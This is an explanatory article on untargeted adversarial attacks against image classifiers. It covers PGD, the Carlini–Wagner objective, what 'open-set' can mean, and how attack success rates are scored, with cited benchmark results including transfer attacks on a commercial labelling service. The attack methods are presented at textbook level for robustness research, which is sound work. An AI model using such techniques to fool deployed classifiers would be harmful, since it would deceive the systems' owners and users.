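# Open-set untargeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers

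## Untargeted attacks, label sets and what "open-set" can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". An adversarial attack alters a picture so that the classifier chooses the wrong class, usually through changes too small for a person to notice. The attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Research on such attacks against deep neural networks dates from about 2014. Some researchers want to protect deployed systems from hostile users, while others use the attacks to learn what a network's answers depend on.

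In the standard experiment, every test picture belongs to a class on a list, the attacker knows the list, the classifier must choose from it, and the attack succeeds if the choice is wrong. None of these conditions holds reliably once a classifier is in use. People photograph things that are on no list, companies do not always publish their lists, some systems answer in free text, and some may decline to answer. Researchers call attacks under such conditions "open-set", but they use the term in different ways, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as a wrong answer when answers can't simply be judged against a list.

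### How a classifier arrives at an answer

A classifier's label set is the list of classes it must choose from. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs used in many of the experiments, has ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The usual version of ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, has 1,000.

For an image $x$, a neural network computes one number for each class $i$. This number is the logit, $Z_i(x)$, and the answer is the class with the highest one:

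$$C(x)=\arg\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Logits have no natural scale, so a further function, the softmax, turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}.$$

The softmax confidence is the probability that softmax assigns to the winning class. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. It predicts "cat" with a confidence of about 70% and a margin of 1. Softmax assigns 26% to "dog" and just under half a percent to each remaining class.

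The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all ten logits were lower by 10, the confidence in "frog" would still be 70%, although every class would have scored badly. The ten confidences also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so if this classifier is given a photograph of a mushroom, some class must still rank first, possibly with high confidence. A confidence of 70% in "frog" therefore compares "frog" with the other nine classes and doesn't directly measure whether the picture shows any of the ten.

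### Goals, budgets and access

Call the unaltered picture the starting image $x$, its correct class $y$, and the attacker's change $\delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if

$$C(x+\delta)\neq y,$$

and a targeted attack with a chosen class $t\neq y$ succeeds only if

$$C(x+\delta)=t.$$

With ten classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of the nine wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one chosen label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore treats untargeted attacks as weaker and omits them from its experiments. It describes an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack toward every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the starting image.

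The attack success rate is the share of evaluated images on which the attack meets its condition. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a classifier is right on 80% of images, the attacker needs no change to succeed on the other 20%. Experimenters usually exclude those images by evaluating only the ones that the classifier gets right before the attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, found this to be an implicit assumption of the work they covered.

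The attacker also has a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, a limit on the size of $\delta$. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

An L-infinity budget limits the change to each colour value separately, while an L2 budget limits the overall change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few values. A common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If all of them change by 8, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74, measured with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change three colour values from zero to full and leave the rest unchanged. Neither measure tracks human perception closely,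 and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which was better.

The budget keeps the change inconspicuous and also preserves the correct label. If $\delta$ is small, an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so nobody has to look at it to know the right answer. A large enough budget removes that guarantee. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle. No classifier or person could recover the original label from that rectangle.

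Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker has the network and its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit. With query access, the attacker can only submit images and read the response, which may contain all the scores, the top few, or just the predicted label. A transfer attack needs neither kind of access to the target. The attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model, a different network they have full access to, and relies on the target making a similar mistake.

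### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the main white-box attack, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test of robustness.

1. Choose a random point within the budget around the starting image.
2. Compute the loss at that point. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(x,y)=-\log F_y(x)$, which grows as the share of the correct class shrinks. In the cat example it is 0.35.
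3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project the result back into the permitted region: any value that has strayed beyond the budget, or beyond the range of valid colours, returns to the nearest permitted value.
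6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and then check the classifier's answer.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big).$$

(The name speaks of descent although the loss goes up, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$, so four steps in one direction move a colour value from its original level to the edge of the budget. They had trained their network on attacked images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. When they prepared the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy of the network and then transferred it, accuracy was 64.2%, which gives some idea of how much white-box access helps an attacker.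 They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better.

PGD in this form has no target class, but it starts out favouring wrong classes that already have a relatively high softmax probability. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's current probability, so in the cat example the upward push on "dog" is about 55 times the push on "frog". How far each logit moves depends on how it responds to the pixels, and the probabilities change as the attack proceeds. The classes favoured at the start often resemble the correct one. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding, deliberately or by default, whether a cat misclassified as a dog should count for as much as a cat misclassified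 as a truck.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

PGD fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as it can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces the error. They stated their objective for targeted attacks. The untargeted version, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a widely used software library, gives it, amounts to

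$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(Z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i(x+\delta)+\kappa,\;0\Big),$$

where $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The left-hand term is the size of the change. Inside the large bracket is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, plus a constant $\kappa$. The bracketed term falls to zero exactly when some wrong class beats the correct one by at least $\kappa$, and from then on the only thing left to reduce is the size of the change.

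The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely leaves the starting image, and if it is too large, the search finds an error without keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. The constant $\kappa$ sets how confident the misclassification must be. At $\kappa = 0$, the image lies just across the decision boundary, and the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a further slight disturbance may restore the original classification.

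Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions in the search for minimal changes, where a single $c$ has to suit the whole path. Cross-entropy did worst, with about a threefold difference in quality between it and the best. Cross-entropy's disadvantage seems to disappear under a fixed budget. When Mądry and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner loss in PGD, thirty steps left their CIFAR-10 network at 46.8% accuracy, and the attack was no stronger than twenty steps with cross-entropy.

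### Where the correct label comes in

An untargeted attack uses the correct label $y$ twice. In the loss, $y$ determines which logit the search pushes down, and the attack succeeds if $C(x+\delta)\neq y$. Recent papers still follow this convention. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) maximises the loss against the true label and counts any other predicted label as a success. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) defines the problem in the same way, although its attacker sees only the predicted label and cannot compute the loss directly.

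Suya and colleagues mention two other possible reference points: the classifier's answer to the starting image, $C(x)$, and the correct label of the altered image, if that has changed. A test against $C(x)$ checks whether the prediction changed. All of these tests agree on images that the classifier initially gets right and that keep their meaning under attack, which is presumably why authors word the goal loosely. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as a changed prediction but uses the correct label in its loss. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) defines success against the classifier's first answer throughout.

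Outside those safe conditions, the tests can disagree. For example, if the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and the attack changes the label to "cat", the attack succeeds under prediction change but fails under the usual definition, because the label is now correct.

The mushroom is a worse case because its correct class is not in the label set. There is no logit $Z_y$, so the loss is undefined and PGD cannot take its first step. Every label the classifier can output is wrong, so the success test $C(x)\neq y$ is true before the attack changes the image, and an attack that does nothing scores 100%. An untargeted attack on such an image therefore needs a substitute for $y$ in both the loss and the success test, and the two substitutes need not be the same.

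### Four things that can be open

The phrase "open-set untargeted attack" has no agreed definition. In a closed-set attack, every image belongs to a class in one shared label set, the attacker knows that set, the classifier can answer only with labels from it, and the classifier cannot decline to answer. Any of these four conditions can fail, and authors differ in which failure they call "open-set".

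"Open-set" can describe the images, as when a mushroom is shown to a classifier whose ten classes are all animals and vehicles. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for images from classes that the classifier never saw in training, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of animals. Such images are often called out-of-distribution, though strictly that term covers any image from a source unlike the training data. *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) also starts from test classes that overlap little or not at all with the training classes, but it treats the task as retrieval, in which the system returns a ranked list of similar pictures. Because the system doesn't assign a class, the attack damages the ranking instead.

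In an open-set attack, as Feng and colleagues use the term, the attacker does not know which images trained the target model or which labels it can produce. The attacked images themselves may be ordinary. For example, someone might alter photographs of dogs before uploading them to an online album, so that the album's software will not tag them correctly, without knowing its training images or possible tags. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), another survey of the field, separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data and of the training procedure. This separation is useful here because an attacker may have one kind of knowledge without the others. The uploader can still compute a loss on a surrogate model that has a class for the dog, but the result is hard to test. *The Importance of Image Interpretation* (Zhao, Dang and Larson, 2022) notes that without the target's label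 set, nobody can be sure that the target could ever output the correct label. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a related obstacle with Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service that does not return scores for every label, so its attack aimed only to remove the top three concepts that the service had found in the original picture.

A phone app that describes whatever is in front of the camera may call a mug "mug", "cup" or "a hot drink on a desk". If the reference label is "mug", an exact string comparison would count the last two as errors, so an attack would be counted as successful on almost any picture. Unlike the mushroom example, where the right answer was missing, this case has too many right answers and no list of them.

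Some classifiers have a reject option, which lets them answer "unknown" instead of choosing a known label. For example, a camera at a self-service till might identify fruit and call an attendant when it does not recognise an item. Fenaux and Kerschbaum allow for this by including a special symbol, ⊥, in the set of possible labels. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) uses "open set" to describe the network itself, meaning one that can answer "unknown". If an altered apple makes the till call an attendant, the condition $C(x+\delta)\neq y$ holds, even though the till has not mistaken the apple for another item. The opposite attack, which makes the till identify an unlisted object as an apple, causes a different kind of failure. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls the first failure "false novelty" and the second "false familiarity".

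The four conditions can occur together. Shao and colleagues, for example, combine unfamiliar images with a classifier that has an extra class for them. But the conditions can also occur separately, so two papers with "open-set" in the title may have none of them in common. A success rate from one paper is then no evidence about the setting studied in the other.

### Three views of a fair test

Many researchers would keep the label set as the measure. They take images whose correct class is on the list and count any other predicted label as a success for the attack. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that mislead a model by adding written words to a picture, counts all misclassifications. It argues that any of them might do harm in a critical setting, and that mistaking one road sign for another is dangerous even if the two look alike. This scoring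 gives every error equal credit. It needs no human judge, and two laboratories using the same images and classifier will get the same number.

A rival view rejects that equality. Zhao and colleagues require a semantic mismatch, meaning that the new label must be wrong in meaning, so they would count a mug classified as a turnip but not one classified as a cup. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a great white shark classified as a tiger shark. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that a robust system should resist every flip alike, but calls for a separate measure of how much damage each flip does. The central question is whether anyone can distinguish a harmless error from a real one without knowing what the classifier is for.

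A third group objects to starting from a test-set photograph before it considers scoring. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask who chooses the starting image and whether a real attacker would need one. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the usual budgeted change to a clean test image a "toy game", good for basic research but a poor model of security. If the attacker may submit any picture, however, there may be no starting image from which to measure a perturbation budget, and evaluators can no longer rely on the budget to establish the correct label. They need another way to determine what the picture shows.

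Attackers can be free to choose the image and still be scored against a fixed label set rather than by meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a public contest in which attackers may submit any image that is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and the defending model may abstain. Scoring uses only those two labels, and a single confident error breaks the defence.

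## The case for scoring against a fixed label set

The conventional rule counts an untargeted attack as a success when $C(x+\delta)\neq y$, where $y$ is the label supplied with the test image. Its most obvious merit is that a program can apply it by comparing two labels. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) ran 59 attacks in 14,950 combinations of attack, classifier, dataset and setting, using 1,000 images for each ImageNet test and 10,000 for each CIFAR-10 test. This required well over 15 million judgments of success or failure. A panel of human judges could not have made that many, and two panels might have disagreed.

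The rule also fits the definition used in certified robustness. An attack can show that a classifier fails, but a failed attack proves little, because a better one might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget will alter the classifier's answer to a given image. If that answer is also correct, then $C(x+\delta)=y$ for every permitted $\delta$, which means that no permitted attack can succeed under the rule. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change, and certificates give a lower bound. Twenty steps of PGD left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 45.8% accuracy, so its robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. If someone could certify correct answers on 30% of the images, the true figure would lie between 30% and 45.8%. Forgiving some label changes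 when scoring the attack would widen this range, because a certificate would still have to rule those changes out.

There is also an argument in principle for counting every changed label. A person sees the same picture before and after a tiny change. If that picture has only one correct label, two different answers can't both be right, so at least one is an error, and no one has to decide how serious it is. A change from one dog breed to another therefore counts, as does a change from a dog to a truck.

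Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, make use of this argument in training. They start from the observation that a wrong answer after an attack was either wrong already or has changed:

$$\Pr[C(x+\delta)\neq y]\;\le\;\Pr[C(x)\neq y]+\Pr[C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)].$$

The last term contains no correct label, so a developer can reduce it using unlabelled pictures. Uesato and colleagues added unlabelled pictures from web searches to the training data, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.58% to 56.30% under the strongest attack then known, at a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They scored accuracy against the correct labels, as usual. The conventional score therefore depends heavily on whether a classifier gives stable answers.

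### Three labels to compare with

Besides the correct label $y$, an evaluator could compare the new answer with either of the two other reference points that Suya and colleagues mention. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give the three tests names. Writing $y'$ for the correct label of the altered image, they are:

- corrupted instance, $C(x+\delta)\neq y$, which is the conventional rule
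- prediction change, $C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)$
- error region, $C(x+\delta)\neq y'$

The table below shows where they agree and disagree when the starting image shows a cat.

| Answer before | Altered image shows | Answer after | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | dog | success | success | success |
| dog | cat | dog | success | failure | success |
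| dog | cat | cat | failure | success | failure |
| cat | dog | dog | success | success | failure |
| cat | dog | cat | failure | failure | success |

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) traces the use of prediction change to early work on deep networks and finds it in much of the later work.

The conventional rule does worse in the last two rows. If the attacker has turned the cat into a dog, the label "dog" is correct, but the conventional rule marks it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues point out that no attack can fool a perfect classifier under the error-region test, yet both other tests may rate it as fragile.

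They also work through a toy problem in which the gap is large. Each input is a string of random bits, and the correct label is "yes" when 4 particular bits are all 1. Suppose a learning algorithm has produced a stricter rule that requires those 4 bits and 16 others to be 1. On a typical string about half of the 20 bits are 0, so an attacker must flip about 10 of them to change the learned rule's output to "yes". Robustness is therefore about 10 flips under prediction change, and nearly the same under the conventional scoring rule. But about 2 flips are enough to set the 4 relevant bits to 1. The correct label is then "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no", and neither test detects the error because both compare against the original input.

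Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error region should be the default definition, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum likewise define an adversarial example by the true label of the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that this is hard to apply because evaluators usually have no labels for the altered images, so it uses the original label instead. This seems reasonable for photographs under a small budget, since a change of 8 in each colour value will rarely turn a cat into a dog. The toy problem is different because flipping 2 bits can reverse the meaning of a string.

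### Which images go into the denominator

Most studies drop the images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack, so that those errors don't count as successful attacks. $C(x)$ and $y$ are the same label on every remaining image, so the conventional rule and prediction change give the same result. However, the success rate no longer describes the whole test set.

If a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 20 of those 80 correctly after it, the attack has turned 60 correct answers into errors. The other 20 images were misclassified both before and after the attack, but 18 of them now have a different wrong label.

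| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after the attack | (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
| Success rate on initially correct images | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Prediction-change rate | (60 + 18) / 100 | 78% |
| Rise in the error rate | (80 − 20) / 100 | 60 points |

All four results describe the same attack on the same classifier, and a paper could report any of the first three as its "attack success rate". An attack that did nothing would score 20% on the first measure and zero on the others. The example also shows how loose the inequality above can be. Adding the initial error rate of 20% to the prediction-change rate of 78% gives 98%, but the true error rate is 80%. The sum is too high because it counts twice the 18 images that were already wrong and also changed label.

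A reader can convert between the first two measures if the paper reports the accuracy before the attack. With $a$ for that accuracy and $s$ for the success rate on initially correct images, and if the initially wrong images stay wrong,

$$\text{error rate after the attack}=1-a(1-s)=1-0.8\times 0.25=0.8.$$

Without $a$, the success rate can mislead. Suppose a second classifier gets only 40 of the same 100 images right, and 20 of those stay right under attack. The attack's success rate is 50%, so this classifier looks more robust than the first, where the rate is 75%, even though both get 20 images right under attack. The comparison is unfair because the filter selects 80 images for the first classifier and 40 for the second, and those 40 are probably easier.

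This problem especially affects comparisons of defences, because training a network to resist attacks often lowers its ordinary accuracy. Zheng, Yan and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, at 76.15% on the ImageNet validation images, and a version trained on attacked images at 64.02%. Robust accuracy avoids the problem by keeping every image in the denominator. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error, since the attacker can choose $\delta=0$.

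### What current benchmarks count

Recent work on transfer attacks has largely kept the fixed label set, but the denominators of the success rates vary. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks and compares them under common settings, with 1,000 labelled ImageNet-compatible images and a perturbation budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. It counts a success whenever the target's prediction differs from the correct label, and divides the successes by the number of adversarial images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which proposes a new transfer attack, also uses 1,000 labelled images and divides the number of adversarial examples that deceive the target by the total number created. Neither formula accounts for whether the target classified the unaltered image correctly.

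*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, uses a different numerator, counting a transfer as successful only if the surrogate and the target both miss the correct label. An altered image that fools the target but not the surrogate therefore does not count, even though the attacker would have achieved their goal.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues use more than one convention in a single benchmark. For attacks that query the target, they count only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. Their transfer tests use the 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. For these tests, they state the attacker's goal as a departure from the correct label but define transferability as a change in prediction. When they shrank the images to study the effect of resolution, the classifiers became less accurate even without an attack. Because this would muddle the transfer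 results, they reported the rise in the success rate instead.

Leaving out the filter seems to have visibly affected Wang and colleagues' results. They prepared adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which has a quite different design, and a network defended by training on adversarial images. On the transformer, I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random starting point, scored 7.5%. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to keep the steps in a steadier direction, scored 14.5%, and GRA, a stronger attack, scored 46.3%. On the defended network, the same three attacks scored 39.7%, 40.6% and 49.7%.

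The defended network probably misclassifies well over a third of these images without any attack, which would explain why a weak attack appears to work five times as well on it as on an undefended network. This is consistent with *BlackboxBench*, where the defended ResNet-50 misclassifies 36% of unaltered validation images, although the networks and images may differ. If the error rate without an attack were 39% here, I-FGSM would have added less than one percentage point and GRA nearly eleven. The unfiltered rates, 39.7% and 49.7%, make the two attacks look much more similar.

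Some studies also use larger test sets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) runs its attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. The study covers 98 undefended and 92 defended models, a scale that would be hard to reach if people had to judge the answers.

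In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) examine attacks that prepare an image on several surrogate models and then refine it with a few queries to the target. They sharply criticize earlier evaluations for neglecting the choice of surrogates, leaving out robust targets, and not checking whether the queries were needed. Across 17 settings, they find that the queries bring little or no benefit. They still measure the attack success rate and the average number of queries per success. Their critique covers which models to attack and how, but does not address what should count as a wrong answer.

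### One image, one correct label

All of these scores depend on the assumption that every test image has exactly one correct label and that the label is on the list. CIFAR-10's test images come close to meeting it, because the ten classes hardly overlap and each picture shows one main object. A photograph of a desk with a mug and a laptop on it violates the assumption if "desk", "mug" and "laptop" are all classes. If the dataset's label is "mug", an attack that changes the classifier's answer to "laptop" counts as a success even though both answers are correct, so the argument that one of two different answers must be wrong fails. If the classifier answers "laptop" before any attack, the filter discards the photograph as misclassified, and the success rate does not reflect that the label was debatable.

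An altered image may have no settled label. Diochnos and colleagues mention attacks on people who see an image only briefly. These attacks produce images so confusing that a person could plausibly answer "I do not know." If the photographs show mushrooms and the label set is CIFAR-10's, which has no mushroom class, the filter removes them all and the success rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

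## The case for scoring by meaning

A mug is also a cup and a piece of tableware, so a classifier can change its answer without making a mistake. The semantic-mismatch criterion of Zhao and colleagues therefore counts an attack on a picture of a mug as successful if the classifier answers "turnip", but not if it answers "cup".

They illustrate it with two altered photographs that they sent to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. The service returned labels still related to dogs for a basenji, a breed of dog, but its labels for a kimono had nothing to do with the picture. Neither set contained the exact test label, so the conventional rule counts both attacks as successes, even though only the kimono attack changed what a user would learn from the labels.

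The case for scoring by meaning rests on the attacker's purpose. Someone who alters a photograph to hide that it shows their dog gains nothing if the classifier's answer moves from "basenji" to "dog". Counting this as a success overstates both the danger to the system's owner and the protection that adversarial changes give someone who wants privacy.

### A test on a commercial service

Scoring by meaning also lets an evaluator test a service whose label set is secret. If the service has a class for "dog" but none for any breed, the conventional rule counts every answer to a picture of a basenji as a success for the attacker, even without an attack. An evaluator who reads the answers can accept "dog" as correct whether or not the service has a class for "basenji".

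Zhao and colleagues tried this with the first 400 images of the 1,000-image competition set that many transfer studies use. They altered each image using four surrogate networks at once, in 300 steps, with a budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. All three attacks were targeted and pushed the surrogates toward a randomly assigned wrong class. "CE" used cross-entropy, "Po+Trip" used a loss built from two distance measures, and "Logit" raised the logit of the target class. They then uploaded each original and its three altered versions to the service's object detection function, which finds and names individual objects, and its label detection function, which describes the picture as a whole. Each returns up to ten answers.

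One judge read all the answers, which took about 27 hours. An attack counted as an untargeted success if none of the answers was related to the test label. "Related" meant naming a broader category, such as "dog" for "basenji". The judge applied the same test to the unaltered images.

| Share of images with no related answer | Unaltered | CE | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 31.5% | 53.0% | 51.75% | 62.5% |
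| Label detection | 9.75% | 34.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

For 126 of the 400 unaltered images, object detection returned nothing related to the test label. This is probably largely because it gave only 2.6 answers per unaltered image on average, while label detection gave almost ten, and two or three answers are much more likely than ten to miss the label. A good part of the gap between the two therefore existed before the attack, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that object detection is much easier to mislead. The Logit attack raised the share of images with no related answer by 31 percentage points for object detection and about 25 for label detection.

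These effects are still substantial for a service that the attackers could not inspect, and the attacks were designed for the harder goal of producing a chosen target class. The service returned an answer related to the target class for only 19.25% of the same Logit images in object detection and 6.25% in label detection.

The definition of "related" is narrower than the argument behind it. "Beagle" is not a broader category that includes "basenji", so a judge who strictly followed the written definition would count a basenji called a beagle as a success for the attacker. The comparison of the mug with the cup suggests that it should not count. The difference may seldom matter with ten answers per image, since a list that contains "beagle" will probably also contain "dog", but it would matter for a classifier that gives a single answer. Zhao and colleagues call for using more judges and measuring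 how much they agree.

Reading the answers also revealed a pattern in the errors. Object detection used 161 different labels on the unaltered images but only 83 on the Logit images. People were common among the original answers, and animals became more common after the attack. Label detection drifted toward "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass", perhaps because the added noise looks like brushwork or foliage. Most of these answers are wrong by any standard, but "plant" would count as correct for a picture of a daisy, so a drift toward broad labels can hide some of the attack's effect.

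### Where the wrong answers land

In a much larger study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined how often a conventional success is a near miss. They used WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet is a database that arranges nouns from the general to the specific, so a beagle comes under dogs, dogs under mammals and mammals under living things.

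The study covered seven networks: five convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two vision transformers. It started from the 19,025 ImageNet validation photographs that all seven classified correctly, and reused adversarial images from the group's earlier work on choosing starting images. That work had run the Carlini–Wagner attack, and PGD for up to 50 steps with a budget of 38 on the 0–255 scale. The researchers kept an image if it was made on one network and fooled another. This gave 289,244 adversarial images, about 15 per starting image, with 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini–Wagner.

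For each of them, Ozbulak and colleagues looked up how the fooled network had ranked the classes on the unaltered photograph. In 71.1% of cases the wrong answer had already been among its top five. Since the correct class held first place, this leaves only four classes out of 999, which a random wrong answer would hit 0.4% of the time. The two runners-up alone accounted for 59.6%. (The text of the paper gives the top-five count as 215,717, which is 74.6% of 289,244. The 71.1% in its table corresponds to about 205,700 images, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

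A highly ranked answer is not necessarily similar in meaning, so the study also counted how often the wrong answer stayed in the same branch of the hierarchy. The canine branch has 130 classes, mostly dog breeds. For images of canines, the wrong answer was another canine in 84.6% of cases. Chance accounts for part of this. Of the 999 wrong answers available for a beagle, 129 are canines, so a random error would be another canine 13% of the time. The table compares several branches with the rate expected by chance.

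| Branch | Classes | Stayed in the branch | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Fungus | 7 | 23.6% | 0.6% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Canines are mistaken for other canines about six and a half times as often as chance would predict. Felines are mistaken for other felines less often, but at more than 40 times the chance rate. Dogs stand out mainly because ImageNet has so many breeds. They also make up a large share of the overall count, since each canine photograph yielded about 21 transferred images, against 14 for the rest. Almost 16% of the conventional successes in the study are a canine mistaken for another canine.

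The bottom row shows that a highly ranked class is not necessarily a similar one. Attacks on images of mechanisms almost never changed the prediction to another mechanism, yet 63.8% of these images ended up with a label from the network's top five. The other highly ranked classes for such an image may be other objects in the scene or things with a similar outline. Some of those labels would correctly describe the image and others would be errors, and WordNet cannot distinguish between them.

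### What stopping early does to the result

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that a large share of untargeted transfer successes are plausible misclassifications, but their procedure favours that result. They checked the other networks after every step of the attack and stopped as soon as the image transferred. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the logit for "dog" has to gain one point on "cat", while "frog" has to gain five, so an attack that stops at the first error will usually stop at "dog". If it had continued to the end of its budget, the prediction might have changed to a class less similar to "cat". The study also left out white-box attacks.

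*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* covers white-box attacks. It ran seven of them on four networks, using 10,000 photographs that the networks classified correctly. One of its measures is the fooling rate at rank $K$, the share of images on which the old answer drops out of the network's top $K$ after the attack:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i)\notin \mathrm{top}_K(x_i+\delta_i)\big].$$

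At $K=1$ this is the ordinary rate of prediction change. Larger values of $K$ distinguish an answer that slipped to second place from one that fell much further in the network's ranking.

The attacks differed in how far they pushed the network's original prediction down its ranking. DeepFool moves an image just across the nearest decision boundary. It almost always swapped the network's top two predictions, and the original never fell below third place on any of the 10,000 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack behaved similarly at the settings used, although a higher learning rate made it more disruptive and the distortion visible. PGD, which continues after the first error, pushed the original prediction much further down. On a summary score from 0 to 1 that increases as the original prediction falls further, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner scored 0.02 on all four networks, while PGD scored between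 0.68 and 0.83.

Near misses are therefore partly a product of the attacker's stopping rule. This does not refute Ozbulak and colleagues' finding, because the original class can fall a long way while the new prediction is still closely related to it. On 800 dog photographs, *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* found that attacks fitted to individual images, including PGD, still often turned one breed into another. But PGD changed the meaning of the prediction more than DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner did. The 71.1% is best read as a result for transferred images that have only just crossed the decision boundary. Most transfer benchmarks run the attack to the end before testing it, so their share of near misses could be lower.

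A nearly correct answer is also different from a correct one. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) attacked photographs that a network had classified correctly, then asked five online workers whether they accepted the network's new answer for each altered image. By the dataset's labels, the network was wrong on 92.04% of the altered images. After correcting for answers that the workers accepted, the error was 76.78%, so about one in six of the attacks that succeeded by the dataset's labels had produced an answer that people accepted.

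The network classified one altered image, of a jeep with a red cross on it, as an ambulance. Workers tended to accept such answers when they saw only the parts of the image that had most influenced the network, and to reject them when they saw the whole image. The attack had worked by shifting the network's attention to the part of the image that supported the wrong answer.

### Scores that build in meaning

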